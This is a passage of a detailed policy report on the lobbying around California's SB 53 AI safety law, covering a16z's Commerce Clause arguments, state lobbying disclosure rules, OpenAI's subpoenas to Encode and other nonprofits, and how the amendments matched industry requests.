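A16z's clearest documented action on SB 53 was a statement about the signed law by Collin McCune, its head of government affairs. Tech Policy Press quoted him as saying that the law had "thoughtful provisions that account for the distinct needs of startups" but was wrong to regulate how companies develop AI. McCune also told Reuters that the "biggest danger" was the precedent of states taking the lead, according to Industry Insider — California.

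The evidence of lobbying before the bill passed is less direct. In early September, Transformer reported that opponents of SB 1047, including a16z and Y Combinator, were now complaining mostly in Wiener's office. They complained of needless paperwork, the exposure of trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, but Transformer did not specify who made which complaint. In a TechCrunch interview, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* (Zeff, 2025), Wiener confirmed that he had talked to investors but did not name any.

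According to an AI-generated abstract of a Politico article, DiFeliciantonio's *How California struck a landmark law to rein in rogue AI* (2025), large companies and "venture capital groups" got the audits removed and the revenue threshold raised. Investors had an obvious reason to want the higher threshold, which spared startups earning between $100 million and $500 million. But the abstract names no firm, and an AI-generated summary is poor evidence of who brought about the changes.

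Y Combinator does not seem to have commented publicly on SB 53, but both firms were fighting New York's RAISE Act at the time. In August, Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that they were backing a "lobbying blitz" for a veto. The RAISE Act's threshold depended on the cost of training a model, so it could cover a startup with plenty of investment and little revenue. Its penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The New York legislature had already passed the bill, so opponents could no longer get it changed in committee.

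Transformer speculated that Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and longtime ally of Governor Newsom, "could convince" the governor that SB 53 was too similar to the bill he had vetoed. There does not seem to be any public account of Conway doing so.

Wiener attributed the quieter year to startups being "less engaged" because the bill focused on the largest companies. Some at a16z may also have been reluctant to lead another campaign. Fortune (2024) reported that Martin Casado, one of the partners who had argued most forcefully against SB 1047, said in December 2024 that he was tired of venture capitalists taking the lead on regulation. Any such reluctance did not last, as the New York campaign shows.

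The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025) pointed out that a16z had also invested in the $1 billion AI startup of Fei-Fei Li, one of the governor's experts. But Li's group recommended the kind of disclosure rules that a16z was criticizing, so the investment is weak evidence that the firm influenced the group's report.

### The constitutional argument

On 2 September 2025, a16z's head of AI policy and its chief legal officer published *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), a post about the limits on state AI laws. They argued that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses, such as fraud, within their borders. They warned that "proposals in California and New York" risked violating the Constitution.

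The post does not name SB 53. Its examples are the RAISE Act, California's AB 1018 on automated decisions about people, and Colorado's SB 205 on algorithmic discrimination. Reporters still mentioned the post in coverage of SB 53, such as *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*. It was reasonable to infer that the post's objections applied to SB 53, because it attacks safety protocols and compelled disclosures, which both SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. The post also criticizes laws that make developers assess "catastrophic" harms, the term used in SB 53, or "critical" harms, the term used in the RAISE Act.

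A16z later discussed SB 53 by name in *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*. Perault questioned three appellate lawyers, who were more cautious than the earlier post had been.

The argument starts from Congress's power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that this power also limits the states, even where Congress has passed no law. This limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, bars a state from discriminating against businesses from other states, as New Jersey did when it closed its landfills to out-of-state garbage. Perault and Ramaswamy accepted that few AI bills do this. They relied instead on the clause's bans on excessively burdening interstate commerce and on regulating conduct outside the state.

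Judges decide whether a burden is excessive using a test called Pike balancing, named after a 1970 case. They weigh the law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, and strike the law down only if the burden is "clearly excessive". Paul Mezzina, one of the lawyers, said courts look for red flags in practice. His example was an Iowa ban on 65-foot truck trailers, which were standard in the rest of the Midwest. Trucking companies had to drive around Iowa or move their cargo to smaller trucks. Iowa said the ban made its roads safer, but the court did not believe 65-foot trailers were more dangerous than the 55-foot ones Iowa allowed.

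### What the pork case changed

In 2023 the Supreme Court made such challenges harder to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, it upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, including those raised in other states.

In a post for a16z, Perault and Ramaswamy wrote that six justices wanted to keep Pike balancing, but that a majority had found the burden on commerce insufficient. They explained that the pork producers could change all their farms, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there. Mezzina said that only four justices thought being able to change methods meant there was no burden on commerce, and that five disagreed. If he is right, the post made the precedent sound worse for a16z's side than it was. Lower courts may still have to follow the four, however, because of a rule for interpreting divided decisions.

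The Court also gave little weight to the law's effects on farms in other states. Mezzina took this to mean that practical effects elsewhere do not make a state law invalid. But he thought the Court might have ruled differently if California had directly banned cruel farming in Iowa whenever the pork later reached California. Allon Kedem, another of the lawyers, said the majority had suggested that only laws linking prices in one state to prices in another are automatically invalid. Lower courts have not settled the matter. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on insulin prices because it controlled sales in other states.

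### How SB 53 would fare

SB 53 is most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge over its reach beyond California. Perault noted in the discussion that no provision limits it to models developed or deployed in the state. Wiener had told legislators that it applied to companies doing business in California, and Kedem said that courts might interpret such a law as having a similar limit to avoid a constitutional problem.

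Even with that limit, some duties could concern events outside California. A large developer must send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and a company in Seattle might do all of that work there. This is fairly close to Mezzina's example of regulating farms in Iowa. The third lawyer, William Jay, worried about laws that stop a company from releasing a model anywhere until it has filed disclosures with one state. SB 53 does require a report before or at the same time as each release, but the company publishes it on its own website and does not need California's permission.

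Some lawyers would add other constitutional grounds to the dormant Commerce Clause objection to extraterritorial laws. Jay mentioned the Due Process Clause, which stops a state from punishing people for conduct that has no connection to the state. Perault said that Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, also relied on other constitutional principles.

The case that SB 53's burden is excessive looks weaker. Perault and Ramaswamy argued that AI developers lack the pork producers' choices because they cannot control where people use their models. That is true of developers that publish their models' weights, but, as Kedem pointed out, a company that runs its model on its own servers can block users by location. Perault and Ramaswamy also argued that developers cannot pass on their costs when their products are free, since "there is simply no price to raise". But SB 53's large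 developers have, by definition, more than $500 million in revenue, so they must charge for some products or services.

The post also argued that a company cannot confine its compliance to California, because a safety framework describes the same model everywhere. But that means a company can use one framework for the whole country, whereas the Iowa truckers had to change their operations every time they crossed the state.

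Perault and Ramaswamy wrote that neither AB 1018 nor the RAISE Act had "a single provision" that strengthened protection against unsafe AI. They were wrong about the RAISE Act, which requires "appropriate safeguards", as they had written earlier in the same post. The criticism fits SB 53 a little better, because that law sets no safety standard. California could still point to the law's whistleblower protections and its duty to warn the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in danger. Nobody knows how large these benefits will be, but a challenger would have to show that the law's burden clearly outweighs them.

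### Does the Little Tech argument hold?

"Little Tech" is a16z's name for startups and small developers. Perault and Ramaswamy argued that safety rules hurt these companies most, because a large company has hundreds of lawyers and a startup may not have one. They cited a study of Europe's privacy law which found that profits fell by 12 percent at small companies and by less than 5 percent at large ones.

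The argument is sound for a law that treats companies of every size alike, but SB 53 puts most of its duties on large companies, for which the post concedes such requirements "might not be so significant." A smaller developer that trains a frontier model must publish its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions. Most companies would put these on a product page anyway. Smaller developers must also follow the incident-reporting and whistleblower rules.

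More startups will probably come under these lighter rules. In its 2024 letter, a16z cited an estimate that the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold each year. A startup that kept up that pace would go from a tenth of SB 53's computing threshold to the full threshold in about 20 months, but it would not have a large developer's duties until its revenue passed $500 million. a16z also complained in the letter that several startups in its portfolio had each raised well over $100 million to train models, but money from investors does not count as revenue under SB 53.

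McCune's praise for the startup provisions suggests that a16z understood this. But Fortune (2025) reported that he also said the law risked "entrenching the biggest players", which is hard to explain because the law gives those companies more work than their smaller rivals.

His argument about precedent was stronger. He feared 50 different sets of rules that startups could not afford to follow, and another state might well copy SB 53 without its revenue threshold. An investor with shares in many startups has good reason to worry about that. But this objection applies to laws that other states might pass, and including a revenue threshold like California's in those laws would address much of it.

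### A second look at the evidence

In April 2026 the same two a16z executives made a different complaint about Pike balancing. They argued in *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) that judges hardly ever have the data to weigh a state law's costs against its benefits, and that even in the original Pike case the Court gave no method for measuring either. They asked whether costs of $3 or $4 for every $1 of benefit would be "clearly excessive", and how a judge should compare economic fragmentation with better cybersecurity. They also quoted two legal scholars who thought that federal courts could not do this "with any rigor absent a sea change" in their approach.

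They proposed collecting more evidence. States would publish estimates of costs, benefits and alternatives with each AI bill, then review the results every six to twelve months. Federal agencies would analyze state laws, and companies could report their compliance costs anonymously. Courts would get training and expert help.

These are mostly sensible ideas, and Ramaswamy and Perault admitted that better evidence might help uphold some laws as well as strike down others. But if judges lack the data to weigh a law's costs against its benefits, a16z probably lacked it too, which undermines a16z's earlier claims. In 2024 the firm told Wiener that SB 1047's burdens were "tremendous" and its benefits "essentially nil". In September 2025 its executives wrote that many state AI laws had costs that "far outweigh" their local benefits. They did not measure the costs and benefits either time.

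From 2027, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual summary of the safety incidents that developers report. These summaries should supply a little of the missing evidence by giving courts some idea of how common such incidents are.

### Leading the Future

A16z's largest political commitment in 2025 was to Leading the Future, a super PAC that was not aimed at any one bill. It launched in August with backing from the firm and from OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Transformer described the aim of both Leading the Future and a separate super PAC launched by Meta as discouraging AI regulation "at all costs".

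The New Republic put its size at $100 million. Meta and a16z together pledged up to $200 million to two super PACs, according to a New York Times report cited in *California’s newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted*. Either amount is far more than lobbying on a single state bill would require.

The fund launched while SB 53 was before the Assembly, shortly before the Appropriations Committee removed the bill's audit requirement on 29 August. Legislators who planned to run again almost certainly knew about it. But Wiener had been negotiating with the bill's opponents since July, and no public evidence links the fund to that amendment. When Zeff asked Wiener whether he felt pressure from the new super PACs, he said that wealthy companies were using them "to try to intimidate elected officials", but that such spending had never really affected how he approached policy.

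### Investors who supported the bill

Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor, spoke in support of SB 53 at the September hearing but is not on the committee's written list. In a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Omidyar's chief executive said that smart guardrails "don't slow innovation—they supercharge it" and that the bill gave companies clarity. Trevi Digital Assets Fund registered its support in writing. Neither is comparable to a16z, and no large venture-capital firm went on record in support of the bill.

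Some of the founders whom a16z claimed to defend also disagreed with it. Wiener told Zeff that startup founders in San Francisco were among the first to raise catastrophic risk with him. Darius Emrani, who runs the startup Scorecard and used to work on autonomous vehicles, said in the same press release that transparency had made self-driving cars safer and could help companies deploy AI agents faster. Scorecard sells tools to companies that build AI agents, so it may gain if their customers trust them more.

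## What money and pressure were used outside the hearings?

Organizations that lobby California officials must report every quarter what they spent and which bills they lobbied on. They do not have to break down their spending by bill, so the reports rarely show what a group spent on SB 53.

### What the lobbying reports show

The 2019 *Lobbying Manual* from California's Fair Political Practices Commission, which advises on lobbying rules, includes a sample report for an association of care providers. The report lists five bills and one regulation in a single box and gives a total of $116,556.96 for the quarter. It breaks that total down by type of payment, such as staff lobbyists' pay and outside firms' fees, but not by bill.

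A total like this is hard to interpret for a large business lobby because it covers every bill the group worked on. CalChamber's total would combine its spending on SB 53 with its spending against AB 1018, the automated-decisions bill. The legislature had considered more than 50 bills to regulate AI since December 2024, according to Pasadena Now, a local news site. The reports are more useful for a small group that hired an outside firm. Lobbying firms report what each client paid and which bills they lobbied on for that client, so if an entry lists only SB 53, the whole fee was for SB 53.

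A report that lists the bill is good evidence that the group took part, even if it gives no separate amount for that bill. Groups may list a bill only if they "actively lobbied" it, meaning that they or a firm they hired contacted an official to influence it, or that they told someone to do so. Monitoring a bill does not count. But the sample report does not show which side the association was on or what changes it wanted. The filings also identify bills by number alone, according to California Target Book's *California Legislature · 2025-2026 Regular Session*, and the legislature reuses numbers, so a search for SB 53 may turn up lobbying on an unrelated bill from an earlier session.

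The reports also came too late for anyone to use them during the debate over the bill. All the lobbying on the published safety rules took place in one quarter, July to September. Groups had until 31 October to file their reports for that quarter, a month after Newsom signed the bill.

Spending on federal lobbying and court cases does not appear in state lobbying reports. In another of the manual's examples, a client pays a firm $15,000 to lobby the state legislature, $10,000 to lobby Congress and $25,000 for a court case, and the firm reports only the $15,000. By the same rule, Encode would not report its campaign against the proposed federal ban on state AI laws, and OpenAI would not report what it paid lawyers to subpoena Encode. Paying to get other people to contact officials does count, according to a fact sheet from the Fair Political Practices Commission.

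Broader totals are even less useful for measuring spending on SB 53. Pasadena Now put the tech industry's political spending in California at $39 million, making it the state's top spender alongside the oil and gas industry. Meta spent nearly $30 million in 2025, but $20 million of that went to its own political committee, which supports candidates who favor AI deregulation. Many other AI bills were under discussion, so the companies would have had reason to spend heavily even without SB 53.

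A group's position letters are better evidence of what it wanted than its payments are, but the public often sees only the excerpts that committee staff choose. In *Half a Billion in Lobbying, Zero Transparency*, Garry Tan complained that California lawmakers had killed two bipartisan bills that would have put lobbyists' position letters online, as at least ten other states do. Tan runs Y Combinator, which campaigned against SB 1047, so the disclosure he wanted might have applied to his own firm.

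### Lobbying in private

Transformer reported that companies and investors now complained mostly in Wiener's office, which is consistent with other accounts of the negotiations. In July, Wiener wrote to Google, Meta, OpenAI and other large companies to ask for their views, according to Project Liberty's newsletter *From veto to victory* (2025). The newsletter also quotes Politico's description of "behind-the-scenes blow-ups and last-minute interventions", but does not name those involved. Newsom said of his own side's dealings with companies, "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry."

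In one request that is public, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Governor Newsom on 11 August to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Transformer pointed out that the European code requires companies to write safety frameworks and model cards but not to publish them in full. OpenAI had signed the code, so Lehane's proposal could have excused it from SB 53's main duty, which is to publish such documents.

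Politico reported in mid-August that OpenAI had also hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic ties over the previous year, including Lehane, according to Transformer. Hiring them made sense in a state with a Democratic governor, but OpenAI had many interests in California besides this bill, such as its own restructuring.

Some of the bill's supporters thought money mattered more than argument. Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, told the Sacramento Bee that Newsom "needs money from the tech industry". Newsom signed the bill anyway. If he was worried about donors, he might have wanted a narrower bill instead of a veto. Steyer's remark is an opinion about Newsom's motives and isn't evidence of a deal.

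### OpenAI's subpoenas

The most direct pressure on Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, came through a lawsuit unrelated to the bill. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued the company for moving away from its original nonprofit structure. Encode filed an amicus brief, which lets an outsider advise a court, supporting some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI filed counterclaims against Musk, partly over his $97.4 billion offer for the company in February 2025, which it called a sham. It told the court that Musk had approached Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about financing the bid, though neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed on, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI therefore had some reason to ask who else had been working with Musk.

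In August, while the bill was before the Assembly, a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Encode's Nathan Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode. The San Francisco Standard reported on the subpoenas in September, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* repeated the Standard's account that OpenAI suspected Musk and Zuckerberg of being behind its critics. On 10 October, eleven days after Newsom signed the bill, Calvin said publicly for the first time, in a post on X, that OpenAI had also wanted his communications about SB 53.

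Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reported that Calvin waited because he did not want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill. Calvin was also reacting to a post in which Lehane wrote that OpenAI had "worked to improve" SB 53.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded by publishing the subpoena's nine requests for documents. They appear in full in *OpenAI #15* by thezvi, a blogger openly critical of the company.

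| Request | What OpenAI wanted documents about | Limited to Musk or his suspected allies? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Musk's involvement in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2 | Coordination with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute on Encode's work concerning OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 3 | Communications with any of them about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 4 | Donations or loans from Musk | Yes |
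| 5 | All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | OpenAI's governance and structure | No |
| 7 | SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | Musk's involvement in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| 9 | The February bid and any other bid for OpenAI | Only in part |

Calvin said OpenAI had demanded his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. The requests do not name those groups, but the seventh covers "all" documents and communications about SB 53, which would include his messages with them about the bill. Some of those messages could have been sensitive, since the bill was partly about protecting employees who report on their companies.

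### Was it intimidation?

Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He conceded that a subpoena to Encode about its funders and any contact with Musk might have been in good faith, but he objected to the visit to his home and the demand for private messages about a bill that legislators were still debating.

Kwon called the subpoena a routine step in litigation. He wrote that Encode had inserted itself into the case by siding with Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding, which "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind Encode. Kwon also wrote that deputies often work part-time serving legal papers, and that the process server had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

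Kwon later addressed the seventh request, saying that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate over what the other side will hand over. He added that the hundreds of other words in the subpoena made its focus on Musk clear. Lawyers do often draft requests this way, but that does not explain why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about SB 53 that had nothing to do with Musk. OpenAI could have limited that request to Musk's involvement, as it did with the request about the open letter.

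Kwon also wrote that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only commented on aligning it with other standards. He was formally right, because OpenAI is not on the committee's list of opponents. But Lehane's proposal could have exempted OpenAI from much of the bill, so the company still had an interest in learning how Encode was lobbying for the bill.

The other subpoenas suggest that SB 53 was not the main reason OpenAI chose its targets. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas, and Encode was the only one of SB 53's three sponsors among them. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, pointed out that the recipients he knew of had all campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, and that several had not filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit. Page was not neutral, since he had worked with some of them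 on an open letter. But opposition to the restructuring explains who got a subpoena better than support for SB 53 or involvement in the lawsuit does.

However, OpenAI asked about legislation more than once. It reportedly asked another of the seven, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, for its communications about SB 1047 and about AB 501, a bill that might have blocked the restructuring. If OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, its main targets were probably opponents of its restructuring, some of whom were also lobbying for laws it disliked.

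Timothy Lee, a journalist, said he had never heard of a company behaving this way in 20 years of covering such cases. He suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That explanation is harder to believe because Kwon defended the breadth of the requests instead of apologizing for it. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and that the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

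### What the subpoenas cost

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had published a long report on OpenAI, received similar demands but no request about SB 53. Its founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, told Field he would not have minded being asked whether Musk funded the group, which had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year. But OpenAI also wanted to know every funder and see every document about its governance. The group's report drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, so handing over everything could have exposed them.

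Johnston did not have to produce everything, but every insurer he then approached for legal insurance turned him down. At least one gave the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as a reason. The San Francisco Foundation, a much larger charity, told OpenAI at a meeting that it had no relationship with Musk, but still got a subpoena months later. That makes it harder to believe that OpenAI only wanted to know whether the groups had a relationship with Musk.

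James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that searching for so many documents or fighting the subpoenas in court would be expensive for small groups. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees. Encode, which had three full-time employees, found lawyers who worked for free. Calvin estimated this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, but he still called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life.

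The subpoena does not seem to have stopped Encode from lobbying, since it still testified for the bill and wrote to Newsom in September. The clearest effect on the public debate was that Calvin did not discuss the seventh request publicly until the bill was law. Legislators who read about the subpoenas in September may not have known that they covered SB 53.

### What the court did

The judges' public criticism of OpenAI was about the breadth of its demands in general. On 9 July the court ruled that evidence about Musk's bid was relevant, according to Quartz. In August a judge said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening", as Field reported. On 29 August a magistrate judge ruled that further discovery on the bid, and on any role Meta or Zuckerberg played, would have to wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy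 Offer, Meta's Role*).

That ruling was not about the nonprofits, although Encode's subpoena also asked about the bid. No judge seems to have ruled publicly on whether Encode had to hand over its messages about SB 53. Encode objected and refused to provide documents, and by both sides' accounts OpenAI did not get the messages. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to the objection. Kwon wrote that the lawyers' exchanges had been civil, that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered and that discovery had closed.

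Musk's lawsuit went to trial in 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The judge dismissed the case and Musk vowed to appeal, PBS reported. Because the jury decided the case on timing, the verdict does not help show whether OpenAI was right to suspect its critics. OpenAI had completed its restructuring in October 2025, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in 2026 that the subpoenas were among the things still unsettling nonprofit leaders.

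### Who funds the advocacy groups?

Kwon wrote that OpenAI had been asking for some time who was paying for Encode's work on both the lawsuit and SB 53. He also asked whether Musk or another competitor was secretly behind the group.

The public evidence supports Encode's denial of ties to Musk. Calvin wrote that Musk did not fund the group, had never spoken to it and was not behind SB 53. Kwon's main evidence was that a safety group had sided with Musk in court, but many people in AI safety opposed the restructuring for their own reasons, and Delaware's attorney general also filed an amicus brief in the case. Johnston also denied taking money from Musk or speaking to him, and said he had once written that Musk ran his own AI company so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison", according to Futurism. The suspicion about Meta is no stronger, because Encode's September letter to Newsom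 attacked social media companies, which an ally of Zuckerberg would be unlikely to do.

Kwon's point about disclosure was stronger. Calvin's denial rules out one donor but doesn't name the others. Page replied that Encode's brief already stated who had funded its work in the Musk case, but that statement does not necessarily cover the rest of Encode's budget or its campaign for SB 53. Page also argued that companies have no general legal right to know who funds their critics. A donor might reasonably want to stay anonymous if a company worth half a trillion dollars was collecting names, but the public also has an interest in knowing who pays for lobbying.

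The trade associations that opposed the bill get money from companies with a direct financial interest in the rules, such as OpenAI, a member of the Business Software Alliance. A membership list shows who supports an association in general, but not which members wanted it to fight this bill. California's quarterly reports do not show who funded the lobbying on either side, because the form for organizations that employ lobbyists covers their lobbying spending but not the donations or membership dues that pay for it.

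## Which amendments match what the groups asked for?

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways in which SB 53 had been narrowed to satisfy its opponents, but did not say who had asked for which change. Readers can use the public record to match requests to changes roughly, by comparing the bill's text before and after each written request. An amendment that follows a request does not prove that the request worked, so readers also need to check who else wanted the same change.

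For eight of the 13 changes, at least one business group had asked for something similar in a public letter. A ninth, the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections, went further than the associations had asked. Nobody asked for the other four in the public letters: the higher revenue threshold, the lower maximum penalty, a ban on local rules for frontier models, and confidentiality for companies' assessments of models they use internally. If the staff were right that all 13 answered the opposition, somebody probably asked for those four in private. Comparing letters with amendments can therefore miss influence as well as exaggerate it.

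### When the text changed

FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a page on a bill-tracking site, records four sets of amendments from July onwards.

| Date of the text | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Wiener adds the safety and transparency rules, with no audits, no revenue threshold and a blank space for the size of the penalties |
| 17 July | Audits from 2030, a $100 million revenue threshold, and penalties of up to $10 million |
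| 2 September | Audits removed, revenue threshold raised to $500 million |
| 5 September | Simpler definitions, less disclosure, fewer reportable incidents, fewer protected whistleblowers, new penalties, and light duties for smaller developers |

The 17 July text contains the amendments Wiener had accepted the day before at a hearing of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The September changes are harder to date because the committee's September list combines them, but two analyses that its staff wrote for the full Assembly help to separate them. The staff wrote that the 2 September text had a $500 million threshold and no audits, but still let the Attorney General redefine who was covered and still protected contractors. They wrote that in the 5 September text, the Department of Technology advised the legislature and only employees were protected.

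Staff wrongly wrote in the earlier analysis that the bill required operators of computing clusters to collect information about their customers, a rule from SB 1047, and that the penalties were still unspecified. But a transcript of the Appropriations Committee's hearing on 29 August confirms what the analysis shows about the audits and the threshold.

The opponents also got rid of an audit requirement, but this is a gain only in comparison with the 17 July text. The 8 July text, which CalChamber and its allies addressed in their first letter, had no such requirement, so its removal only restored their original position.

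### The audit requirement

From 1 January 2030, every large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor would have reported whether the company had "substantially complied" with its own safety protocol and identified any part of the protocol that was too unclear to check. According to the amendments printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor would have had access to everything the company produced to comply with the law, and any other material reasonably needed for the audit. The company would have kept the full report for five years, and the Attorney General would have received only a high-level summary.

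The audit requirement came from the privacy committee, whose staff argued that a company should not be the only judge of its own safety practices, just as students should not grade their own exams. They conceded that few qualified auditors existed, so they gave the market four years to grow and hoped the requirement would help create it. The committee had considered the problem before, since its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wrote two other bills that dealt with AI audits, AB 1018 and AB 1405.

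Committee staff relied heavily on the governor's experts, who had praised outside evaluation of AI models for three reasons: thousands of people can take part, they come from more varied backgrounds than a company's employees, and they have no commercial ties to the developer. Those reasons support the committee's audit less well than the staff suggested. A single firm checking a company's paperwork does not bring thousands of testers or much variety, and it would have a commercial tie because the developer would choose and pay it. The audit would usefully have shown whether a company kept its promises, but not whether keeping them would make its models safe.

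CalChamber's lobbyist, Ronak Daylami, objected on the day the committee adopted the amendment, arguing that nobody understood the technology better than its developers. The expert report that CalChamber was quoting against the bill states almost the opposite, that "developers alone are simply inadequate" at fully understanding the technology, especially its risks.

Daylami also said that New York's RAISE Act did not require audits. Committee staff had cited New York as one reason for adding an audit requirement, and in July they called audits "arguably the most significant difference" between the two bills. Daylami was probably right, since the staff's footnote links to a version of the New York bill marked "A", which may not have been the last one, and the staff dropped the claim in September. Her correction removed a precedent for audits but did not show that audits were a bad idea.

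The Business Software Alliance made the fullest public case against the audit requirement in *Senate Bill 53* (2025), its 21 August letter to the Appropriations Committee. BSA called the audits premature. It wrote that businesses had few established ways to choose a competent auditor, and that auditors had no common standards like those in accounting. It also thought the bill's definitions were too vague to audit against.

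The shortage of standards was a real problem, and four years might not have been enough to solve it. But BSA was partly describing a harder job than the one in the bill. An auditor would have needed common standards to certify that a model was safe, whereas checking whether a company had run the tests it promised would mainly have required the company's protocol and records. If the protocol was too vague, the auditor only had to report that.

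BSA also worried that an auditor might see trade secrets or customers' personal data, and that access to the AI system could create a security risk. These are ordinary concerns about auditing, and contracts can deal with some of them. BSA went too far when it wrote that the bill offered "no protection" for confidential information in the summary sent to the Attorney General. The 17 July amendments exempted those summaries from public records requests and barred the Attorney General from including anything in the annual report that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. BSA could fairly have complained that the Attorney General was allowed to share the summaries with the legislature, the governor and federal agencies.

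On 29 August Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, read out decisions on 261 bills, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025), a transcript of the hearing. SB 53 would pass with amendments "to strike the third party audit requirement" and to raise the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. She gave no reason. The 2 September text included both changes. The audit requirement had been in the bill for less than seven weeks.

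Cost is a poor explanation for removing the audits, although Wicks opened the hearing by talking about the budget. Developers would have paid for the audits, and the Attorney General's office would have had no role in them until 2030. The office's estimate of about $2 million a year covered receiving incident reports, investigating and enforcing the law, and most of that work remained in the bill.

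Wicks announced "author's amendments" for dozens of other bills but said only "as amended" for SB 53. This hints that the committee dropped the audits, although Wiener may have agreed beforehand. Business opposition is the most likely reason. CalChamber, BSA and the Consumer Technology Association had all objected to the audits, and large AI companies may have done so privately. The audits were also easy to give up, because they would not have started for more than four years and the bill's sponsors had not publicly asked for them.

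### The other requests

The table covers the main requests from CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, as well as BSA's main requests about incidents. The July column describes the bill's text after the privacy committee's amendments.

| Request | July text | September text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the overlapping definitions | Separate terms for "catastrophic risk" and "dangerous capability" | One definition of catastrophic risk | Met |
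| Less detail in safety plans | "In specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" each topic | Met |
| Accept existing model cards | A separate transparency report | The report can be part of a model card or system card | Met |
| No rulemaking by the Attorney General | The Attorney General can redefine "large developer" | The Department of Technology advises and the legislature decides | Met |
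| Fewer reportable incidents | Includes any unauthorized access to model weights | Includes such access only if it causes death or injury | Met |
| Leave out low-risk small models | The developer must justify leaving them out | Only models above the computing threshold | Met |
| Penalize only intentional or reckless false statements | No intent standard | Exception for reasonable statements made in good faith | Partly met |
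| Count only risks that AI adds to existing ones | No comparison with other sources | Excludes information available elsewhere | Partly met |
| Flexible deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 15 days, but companies can amend the report later | Partly met |
| Regulate by model risk, not developer size | Computing and $100 million in revenue | Computing and $500 million, with light duties below that | Refused |
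| At least 60 days to fix a violation | 30 days for a first minor violation | None | Refused |
| No duties for models that others have modified | Not clearly addressed | Not clearly addressed | Refused |
| Rely on existing whistleblower law | Special rules | Special rules that protect fewer people | Refused |

The associations made the last request only in September, when the text was effectively final. They made the others in July or August, so Wiener had time to consider them.

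### The closest matches

Some amendments resemble the associations' letter so closely that coincidence seems unlikely. In July the associations listed six things that a safety protocol should leave out: blackmail, theft by deception, cyber threats, publicly available data, "nonmaterial contribution" and "federation operation", presumably a slip for federal operations. The September text excludes three of these from the definition of catastrophic risk: information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it, and lawful activity of the federal government. The definition still covers extortion, theft and cyberattacks.

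Even here, Wiener's office may have taken some of the wording from SB 1047, which had similar exclusions for public information and for models that did not materially contribute to a harm. The federal exclusion is better evidence that the associations influenced the bill. A fourth exclusion, for losses in the value of a company's shares, does not appear in any of the public letters. Perhaps somebody pointed out that bad news about an AI model could easily reduce a developer's market value by $1 billion without hurting anyone.

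The change to transparency reports matches the associations' request almost as closely. They got the summaries they had asked for, and large developers need only state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The July text also required developers to disclose how much access the evaluators had, whether they were independent and whether the company had restricted what they could say. Without those details, readers of a report cannot easily tell whether the outside testing was thorough or brief.

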